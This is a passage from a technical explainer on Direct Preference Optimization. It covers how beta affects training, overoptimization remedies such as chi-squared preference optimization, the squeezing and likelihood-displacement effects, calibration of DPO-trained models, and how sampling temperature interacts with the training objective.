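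A wider sweep covered 14 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3, with one to five seeds each. The divergence and the average margin both peaked at around β = 0.0025 to 0.003, which puts g at about 0.0006. The table compares the formula's stopping margins for this g with the measured averages over the validation pairs. No run used β = 0.1, so the averages in that row are interpolated between those at β = 0.075 and 0.2.

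| β | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured average margin | KL per token | Preference implied by the average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 | 51% |
| 0.00276 | 464 | 152 (at 0.0025 and 0.003) | 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 51 | about 20 | about 0.05 | 88% |

The formula predicts the shape of the curve correctly but overestimates its height. Above the dead zone, measured margins are about a quarter to two fifths of the predicted ones. Kruzhilov explains that the formula describes a single idealized pair, while the measurements average over many pairs with very different margins. The match in shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because the value of g comes from the same sweep as the measurements.

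Training still changes the model in the dead zone, so the formula is better at locating the peak than at predicting where learning stops. At β = 0.001 the model moved further from the reference than it did at β = 0.075, where the divergence was only 0.07. Even at β = 0.0005 the average margin was 16, slightly more than the 15 measured at β = 0.2. Kruzhilov attributes movement inside the zone to random updates and other finite-sample effects.

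The last column of the table applies the preference curve, σ(βΔ), to the average margin and shows how training can miss the optimum in either direction. If the true share were 80%, the runs at β = 0.01 and below would have stopped short of the optimum, while a run at β = 0.1 would have gone past it. At β = 0.3, the average margin of 12 implies a preference of 98%, so the predicted preference would overshoot further, although the policy has barely moved from the reference.

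A single run can also overshoot on some pairs and fall short on others. At β = 0.01, the median margin was 49, which implies a 62% preference, while the top 5% of pairs had margins above about 321, which implies a preference of at least 96%.

The peak is at a β well below the values most developers use. In this sweep, lowering β as far as 0.01 moved the policy further from the reference, as the standard theory predicts. Only below the peak was the effect reversed, because a smaller β slowed the policy's movement and so kept it closer to the reference.

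### How far AdamW hides the effect

This effect is easy to see with plain SGD, but AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Since β multiplies both the gradient and the estimate, it cancels out of the step size. However, β remains inside the logistic function, where it controls how the signal fades as margins grow.

The cancellation fails when gradients are tiny because the small constant that AdamW adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, then dominates the divisor. Kruzhilov estimated from training logs the β at which this constant would halve the step size. At the start of training, it was about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.00000065 for Qwen3-4B. Both thresholds fell as gradients grew during training.

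Runs with AdamW on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, are consistent with this. Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference model with β at 0.000001 or below, but clearly learned at 0.001. For β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range by Kruzhilov's account, AdamW compensates so well that developers rarely notice the problem. The dead zone therefore mainly matters for people who use SGD or extremely small values of β. However, AdamW doesn't give the DPO loss a minimum, so when labels are unanimous, the final margin still depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

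Comparisons between loss functions need similar care. In the form of IPO above, the slope at the start of training is 1/β, so a smaller β makes the first updates larger. At β = 0.1 this slope is 10, which is 200 times DPO's. Azar and colleagues' version multiplies the loss by β, so its initial slope is 1 at any β. Under SGD, two researchers could both use "IPO with β = 0.1" and the same learning rate, yet one's first step could be ten times as large as the other's.

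### Why losses at different β can't be compared

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. With β = 0.01 and a margin of 100, the product is 1 and the loss is 0.313. With β = 0.02 and a margin of 50, the loss is the same, although the first policy has moved twice as far from the reference in log-odds.

Kruzhilov produced this coincidence in practice by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, using half the learning rate for the larger β and four seeds per setting. After six passes through the data, the validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 per token.

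The models also performed differently, even though their loss curves matched. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate was 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. Loss curves don't always match, however. In a similar comparison on HH-RLHF, which has noisier labels, validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

The loss can also be misleading when comparing runs with different β. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the average margin was 122 at β = 0.002 and 22 at β = 0.075. A response pair with the average margin would have a loss of 0.58 at the smaller β and 0.18 at the larger one, so the run that separated the responses much more strongly would look worse. Choosing β by the lowest validation loss therefore favors large values for reasons unrelated to model quality.

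### The centered-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled version of DPO that separates the two effects of β:

L_c = (1/β) × log( (1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2 )

This loss equals the ordinary DPO loss minus log 2, with the result divided by β. For any fixed β above zero, subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The slope with respect to the margin becomes σ(−βΔ), without the β in front. It starts at 1/2 for every β, so a small β no longer shrinks the first updates.

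The stopping margin is then (1/β) × log((1 − g)/g), where g is now a threshold on the rescaled slope. Halving β doubles this margin, and there is no dead zone or peak. The two examples that share a DPO loss of 0.313 have different centered losses, −38 at β = 0.01 and −19 at β = 0.02. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the straight line −Δ/2, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others.

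Under SGD, the rescaled loss should behave just like ordinary DPO if its learning rate is β times the ordinary one, and Kruzhilov found that it did. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the win rates at β = 0.01 were 49.4% for the centered loss and 48.6% for ordinary DPO. At β = 0.02, they were 63.4% and 62.4%. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds for each loss and β = 0.01, the centered loss had a win rate of 55.5% and ordinary DPO 54.7%. None of the differences across the reported benchmarks was statistically significant.

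The new loss makes tuning easier to interpret but doesn't produce better models by itself. A developer can change β without also changing the initial step size, and can see from the loss when one run has moved much further than another, but still has to choose β by testing the resulting models. The experiments used models of up to about 4 billion parameters and trained only LoRA adapters, so larger models and full fine-tuning might behave differently.

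### Responses that the data don't cover

A good margin on the training pairs doesn't determine how likely the model is to give other responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses, A, B and C, equal probability, and raters compare only A and B, always choosing A. At β = 0.1, any policy that makes A 148 times as likely as B has an IPO loss of zero. One such policy gives 99% to A, 0.7% to B and 0.3% to C. Another gives 14.8% to A, 0.1% to B and 85.1% to C, a response nobody has judged. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data can contain every response the policy can write, a condition no real dataset comes close to meeting.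 Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that trains the policy to keep imitating the reference model's training examples.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a model gets worse during training because it drifts towards responses whose rewards the data can't establish. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, and logarithms grow slowly. If the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 50%, the ratio is 500,000 but its logarithm is only 13.1. That response adds about 6.6 to the divergence, or 0.66 to the penalty at β = 0.1, which a modest error in the response's estimated reward could outweigh.

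The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, up to constants, so the same response would add 250,000. Huang and colleagues show that if the learned rewards are accurate on the reference model's responses, their error on another policy's responses grows no faster than the square root of one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, needs only a small change to DPO. Wherever DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_ref, the new loss uses z + log z:

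L = −log σ( clip( β × [ (z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l) ] ) )

The added z supplies the chi-squared penalty, while the logarithm keeps every probability above zero. The clip function limits the difference in implicit rewards to a fixed range. Pairs with one label therefore have a stopping point, because widening the difference beyond the limit no longer lowers the loss.

Adding the chi-squared term matters most for responses with high estimated rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as about e^10, or 22,000. With the chi-squared term, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

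A small version of an example from Huang and colleagues illustrates the difference with four responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 50%, B and C 5% each, and D 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. By chance, the training pairs contain neither B nor C, so the data can't show which of the two is good, and their learned rewards are swapped.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of C | Average true reward |
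|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

DPO assigns almost all the probability to a response that doesn't appear in the data. A and D, the only responses in the data, both become less likely than they were under the reference model. This is one possible explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of chosen responses as well as rejected ones.

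A larger β recovers much of the lost reward in this small case, since DPO at β = 0.5 would have an average reward of about 0.33. The theoretical objection is that the β DPO needs shrinks too slowly as the dataset grows. In the general example with n pairs, two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n). DPO overoptimizes if β is below 1/(2 log n), which is still 0.036 for a million pairs. Larger values avoid this but keep the policy too close to the reference. The chi-squared method can use a β proportional to 1/√n, or about 0.001 for a million pairs, so it gets much closer to always choosing A.

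More generally, Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is meant to match. The amount DPO needs depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Adding an imitation term to DPO is not enough to get the same guarantee, because they show that this combination also fails on their example.

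Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give a similar guarantee for a different method, PEPO. It splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a policy on each with a loss like DPO's, and combines the policies with a worst-case rule that favors responses on which they agree. A few chance labels may raise a response's probability in one policy, but they are unlikely to do so in every policy. The guarantee applies to the tabular setting, where each response has its own adjustable probability, whereas updating a language model on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

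## Overconfidence in DPO-trained models

The DPO loss compares whole responses, but overconfidence is easiest to see in single tokens, such as the letter "B" on a multiple-choice test. Training can widen the margin between two responses only by changing the scores of individual tokens. Many of these changes raise the probability the model assigns to its top choice, whether or not that choice is right.

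### Pushing down unlikely tokens

Two responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a few tokens. After that point, the rejected response's tokens appear in contexts that don't occur in the chosen response. In those contexts, DPO's only direct effect is to lower the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens.

Suppose training could adjust the token scores directly. To make a token with probability p less likely, a gradient step would lower its score in proportion to 1 − p and raise each of the other tokens' scores in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 for four possible tokens.

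| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, raises A's probability by 9 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which the step didn't target. Pushing down A, the top token, flattens the distribution instead.

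Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, lowering one label's probability always raises the probability of the most likely remaining label. To look for the same pattern in language models, they trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the chosen response, the rejected response, rephrasings of both and several kinds of unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO.

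To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In a response of 100 tokens, this would raise the typical top token's probability from 32% to 53%. These tokens gained because they were already the most likely, so a model that favoured a wrong date before training could end up giving it a higher probability.

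The effect should be weaker when the rejected responses come from the model itself, because they contain more of its likely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason why DPO often works better on a model's own responses than on a fixed dataset. Ren and Sutherland tested a remedy that takes less compute. They fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected ones more likely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The top tokens' probabilities also rose more slowly, although the experiment didn't measure calibration.

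*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces squeezing to the updates from rejected answers. To counter it, the paper proposes an optimizer that avoids directions in which the loss has high curvature.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

The top token doesn't always gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely on average even as the loss falls. They reproduced it with one-token responses to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the preferred answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer one word to another.

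| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No", "Yes" |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

This happens because of how a network computes scores. It represents the context as one vector and each token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the chosen token is "No", with vector (2, 0), the rejected token is "Never", with vector (3, 1), and a third token, "Yes", has vector (−2, 0). A step of (−1, −1), the difference between "No" and "Never", changes the score of "No" by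 −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. This is because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share.

The same failure can occur with longer responses. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this by removing the preference pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations.

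Ren and Sutherland regard these results as consistent with theirs, but the first row of the table doesn't fit a simple rule that the top token gains probability. "Yes" started at 99% and lost nearly all of it, because all the tokens share the same network and training can't adjust their scores separately. Much of that probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, so measuring only the exact token "Yes" would misleadingly show a collapse in confidence.

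### Raters' preference for typical text

The preference labels can sharpen a model too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (This α has nothing to do with the entropy weight of Slocum and colleagues.) Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

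π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Among equally useful responses, the optimal policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy raised to a power above 1. This is the same as applying a sequence-level temperature below 1 to the reference, and a smaller β lowers that temperature further.

To estimate α, Zhang and Yu's team took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and helpfulness separately. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and some of the labels came from GPT-4.

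If the estimate is accurate, the sharpening is strong. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference writes one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, the optimal policy writes the first 94% of the time.

However, the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the equivalent α is 100 times smaller. The exponent falls to 1.06, and the first joke's share rises only from 60% to 61%. The data support the claim that the bias exists, but they don't show that it sharpens long responses much. It could matter more for very short answers, if the same α applies to them.

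Zhang and Yu's team also measured the variety of poems written by successive versions of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety in absolute terms, but DPO roughly halved what was left. When the team asked the DPO version for several poems with a probability for each, the score rose to about 30%, so the model could still produce much of the original variety with a different prompt.

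### Overconfidence on multiple-choice tests

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, connect overconfidence to the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described in 2024. They argue that a model's tendency to favor chosen responses too strongly generalizes to unseen pairs, and then to the options of a multiple-choice question. The model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, even when there is little basis for choosing it.

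The tested models were three trained with DPO (Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B) and one trained with RLHF (Vicuna-7B). The questions came from MMLU (many academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Each model was prompted to answer with a single letter. Its confidence in an option was the probability of that option's letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters.

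Xiao and Hou's team compared two ways to reduce overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number chosen to minimize calibration error on separate questions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model further on 3,000 questions labeled with the letters of the correct answers, using the ordinary supervised loss. The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets.

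| Model | ECE before repair | After temperature scaling | After calibration-aware fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62% → 64% |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63% → 65% |
| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43% → 45% |

Before supervised fine-tuning, the DPO models' confidence was off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning helps because its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The loss is 0.01 when the model assigns the correct letter a probability of 99%, but 4.6 when it assigns 1%. Fine-tuning also left general response quality roughly unchanged. The fine-tuned models won 46% to 62% of comparisons with the original models, as judged by GPT-4.

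These ECE figures cover only the option that each model rated most likely. Xiao and Hou's team also report classwise error, which covers the probabilities of all the options. On that measure, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning for all four models on the same questions. For Olmo2, for example, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.087 to 0.036, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.080. Fine-tuning is therefore the better repair only if the user doesn't need probabilities for the other options.

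The four models also aren't a random sample, because Xiao and Hou's team chose them for their poor calibration. They report that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. They used the Tulu version instead, partly because it was a harder case and partly because the official model's developers didn't release clearly separate versions for each training stage. The results therefore show that overconfidence can be severe after DPO, but not how common it is.

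### The calibratable regime

Calibrating a model might not be worthwhile if it made the model less accurate. Xiao and Hou's team define a threshold as the highest accuracy that current models can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below this threshold is in the calibratable regime, where it can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it must have some calibration error.

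In their experiments, calibration-aware fine-tuning reduced ECE while slightly raising accuracy, which suggests that the original models were below the threshold. A version that also trained on the question text and added a miscalibration penalty raised Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu's accuracy to 83% but left an ECE of 0.090. They interpret this as the model crossing into the non-calibratable regime.

They leave open where the threshold lies, and accuracy alone can't determine it. A model that is right 83% of the time could have an ECE of zero by stating 83% confidence in every answer. Its confidence would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

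### Three training methods on one model

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured models' calibration and their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and DPO. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, including yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and trivia. The DPO run used β = 0.05.

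For the mathematics and trivia tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
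| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The DPO model was much more overconfident than the supervised one, but DPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) relative to the starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the drop to DPO's higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence stays close to 100%. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because on the two trivia tasks accuracy fell slightly, yet ECE still dropped from 0.255 to 0.172 without supporting documents and from 0.158 to 0.123 with them.

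Xie, Liu and Yao explain the difference between methods by saying that supervised fine-tuning matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, whereas DPO fits only the comparison between two responses. However, the rejected responses in their experiment were unusual. They used a random wrong label for labeled tasks and an empty string for the mathematics and trivia answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, reports that squeezing arises precisely when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already finds very unlikely. Random wrong labels and empty strings would often be easy negatives.

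Yes/no questions have only one wrong label, so the choice of rejected response can't be the cause of overconfidence on them. The DPO model was still saturated on these questions. When Xie, Liu and Yao sorted its answers into ten groups by confidence, nine had an average confidence of 100% to three decimal places, but their accuracies ranged from 76% to 96%. AUROC on this task fell from 0.817 to 0.761.

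Random wrong labels also fit DPO's theory well. Suppose a set of questions look alike to the model, and label i is correct with probability pᵢ. If the rejected label is chosen at random from the others, label i beats label j in the ratio pᵢ to pⱼ, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. By the 1/β power law, training at β = 0.05 then raises this ratio to the power 20. If there are two labels, correct 60% and 40% of the time, and the reference is neutral, the optimal DPO policy picks the more likely label 99.97% of the time, while the optimal policy under supervised fine-tuning picks it 60% of the time. A small β is therefore enough to produce the overconfidence, even with well-chosen pairs.

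Using empty strings as rejected responses is harder to defend, because it trains the model to write something but not to tell which answer is right. DPO's largest loss of AUROC was on the mathematics task, from 0.773 to 0.629, while GRPO raised it to 0.799. The empty strings may have contributed to this loss, but their effect is hard to isolate because the DPO data also included yes/no pairs for judging the mathematics answers. A fairer test would use the model's own mistakes as rejected responses, try several values of β and start from a well-calibrated model.

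### Repairing confidence with one temperature

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature T, but is meant to correct the model's confidence. It doesn't change the model's weights or its top answer to a multiple-choice question.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated at T = 1, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. For example, if one of two options scores 4 higher than the other, the model's confidence in it is 98% at T = 1 and 83% at T = 2.5. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature couldn't correct.

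The theory of DPO explains why a single temperature can correct overconfidence in the simplest case, where the reference model favors neither answer and each answer is one token. The optimal policy then multiplies the raters' log-odds by 1/β, and setting T = 1/β would undo this exactly. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, β = 0.1 gives it a probability of 99.9999%, and T = 10 brings it back to 80%. However, this is the share of raters who prefer the answer, which may differ from how often the answer is correct. Real training runs also overshoot the optimum on some pairs and fall short on others.

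When the distortion varies, a single T is a compromise. Suppose a model has 98% confidence in all its answers, but is right 83% of the time on geography and 60% of the time on medicine. Matching confidence to accuracy requires T = 2.5 for geography and T = 9.9 for medicine. With equal numbers of questions from both, the best single value is about 4.3, which gives every answer a confidence of 71.5%. The combined ECE is then zero, even though the model is underconfident by 11.5 points on geography and overconfident by 11.5 points on medicine.

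Xiao and Hou's team tested how well a fitted temperature carries over to new questions by applying each model's repairs, without refitting them, to the ARC-Challenge dataset of science questions.

| Model | ECE before repair | After temperature scaling | After calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
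| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

For Olmo2, the temperature removed more than half of the error on the original datasets but only an eighth of it here. For Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and Vicuna, adjusting the temperature worked as well as fine-tuning or better. A developer can't know which outcome to expect without testing on the questions the model will face.

A single temperature also can't improve the ranking of yes/no answers by confidence. If the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, dividing both score gaps by the same T leaves them in the same order. Temperature scaling could therefore reduce the Qwen3 model's ECE on yes/no questions, but it couldn't restore the AUROC the model lost during DPO.

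Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, address this by training a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks while keeping the gains from RLHF. Slocum and colleagues instead prevent the sharpening during training by using separate weights for entropy and the reference model.

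Adjusting the temperature can't fix an overconfident tone either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still used phrases of certainty more often than phrases of doubt, even at the highest sampling temperatures. A reward model in the same study gave confident phrases an average score of 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9, so preference training may make models more confident in their wording as well as in their probabilities.

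### Separating DPO from earlier training

Most calibration studies compare a finished model with its starting point, so they don't show which training stage harmed calibration. For example, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities, but that result doesn't involve DPO.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tülu 3 and a family of Mistral models across training stages. The first token of their answers became more predictable at each stage. DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed it increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. This count depends on the threshold for "confident", because a modest sharpening of the model's probabilities can push many errors over it at once. The increase therefore does not measure how much worse average calibration became.

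DPO did not worsen calibration in *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes giving uncertain preference pairs less influence. Average ECE was 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.101 after ordinary DPO, and 0.087 after the proposed method. But the confidence scores came from a verifier and a judge, so these results don't contradict the evidence that DPO sharpens a model's own token probabilities.

Nearly all calibration figures for DPO also use the probability of a single token, either an option letter or a "Yes". The total probability of a paragraph isn't a usable measure of whether the paragraph is true, because it can contain several claims and its probability falls with every added word. Xiao and Hou's team leave free-form answers to future work.

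*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that the calibration of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can differ before and after they reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before reasoning but gave the most useful confidence signal afterwards. The study didn't include DPO, but its results suggest that testing a model on immediate multiple-choice answers may be a poor way to judge how far to trust the answers it gives after long reasoning.

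## Sampling a DPO-trained model at temperatures other than 1

Raising the sampling temperature T can correct a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question without changing its top answer. In longer responses, changing T also changes the text. DPO's derivation covers only the policy at T = 1, so it guarantees nothing about text sampled at T = 0.7 or T = 1.3.

### What the training guarantee covers

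Suppose that sampling the optimal policy at T raised the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T, as a sequence-level temperature of s = T would. The deployed policy would then be, up to a normalizing constant,

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/T) × exp(r(x, y) / (βT))

Sampling at temperature T divides the reward by βT instead of β, so βT acts as an effective β. A model trained at β = 0.1 and sampled at T = 0.7 has an effective β of 0.07. But lowering T also sharpens the reference distribution, which training with a smaller β leaves unchanged.

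Suppose 60% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂. The table gives the share of y₁ under the optimal policy, first with a neutral reference and then with one that favors y₂ by 4 to 1.

| Training and sampling | Neutral reference | Reference favors y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, T = 1 | 69% | 36% |
| β = 0.5, T = 0.5 | 84% | 24% |
| β = 0.25, T = 1 | 84% | 56% |

With a neutral reference, halving T has the same effect as halving β. With the other reference, which favors the response raters like less, the two changes move the policy in opposite directions. Halving β gives the raters' preference enough weight to overcome the reference, while halving T raises the probability of the response the trained policy already favors, which is still the one the reference favors.

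Even in the neutral case, the policy at T = 0.5 does worse on the training objective, because the average reward rises by 0.058 but the KL penalty rises by 0.085. The sharper policy is optimal for a different objective, which Slocum and colleagues use to weight entropy and the reference separately, with the entropy weight reduced from β to βT.

### Temperature per token and temperature per response

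In practice, samplers apply T one token at a time, which has a different effect. Suppose a prompt asks for a story. With probability 0.6 the model starts with token A, which leads to ten equally likely stories. With probability 0.4 it starts with token B, which leads to a refusal that is always worded the same way. As complete responses, the refusal has probability 0.4 and each story has probability 0.06.

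At T = 0.5, the token rule squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to sum to 1, so the model refuses 31% of the time. The whole-response rule squares the probability of each complete response. The ten stories get 0.0036 each, or 0.036 in total, against 0.16 for the refusal, so the model refuses 82% of the time.

| T | Refusals, token rule | Refusals, whole-response rule |
|---|---|---|
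| 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 21% |

The token rule rescales at every step, while the whole-response rule rescales once, over complete responses (*Power-SMC*, 2026). Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two rules are equivalent. They point out that the token rule adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token and then raises the sum to a power, while the whole-response rule raises each continuation's probability to the power before adding. The whole-response rule therefore favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

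Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the gap. Write a for 1/T. For any two candidate tokens A and B,

whole-response odds of A = token-rule odds of A × exp((1 − a) × (H_A − H_B))

H_A is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after A, a measure of how spread out they are. It equals log(Σ qᵃ) / (1 − a), where q runs over the probabilities of the continuations. In the story example at T = 0.5, a is 2, H_A is log 10 and H_B is zero, so the correction factor is 1/10. The token rule gives A odds of 2.25 to 1, and the correction reduces them to 0.225 to 1, so the chance of a refusal is 82%.

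The correction shrinks as a response nears its end, because less text remains to be generated. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two rules coincide at the last token. The effective-β formula is therefore exact for one-token answers, such as an option letter. For a paragraph, lowering the ordinary sampling temperature doesn't correspond to any single change in β.

The token rule can even reverse the ranking of complete responses. In this example, greedy decoding (sampling at T = 0) always produces a story, although the refusal is more than six times as likely as any one story. Slocum and colleagues stress that a sequence-level temperature preserves the ranking, so the most likely response at s = 1 stays the most likely at any other s.

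Exact whole-response sampling is impractical, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising a draft. Their algorithm picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is under the sharpened distribution. Without any training, this came close to GRPO's results on mathematics, but it required generating much more text. Most users of a DPO-trained model have only the token rule, so all the experiments below use it.

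### Win rates at low temperatures

The original DPO paper compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-4 then compared these with summaries written by people. Both methods did best at T = 0, where DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's win rate was much less sensitive to temperature.

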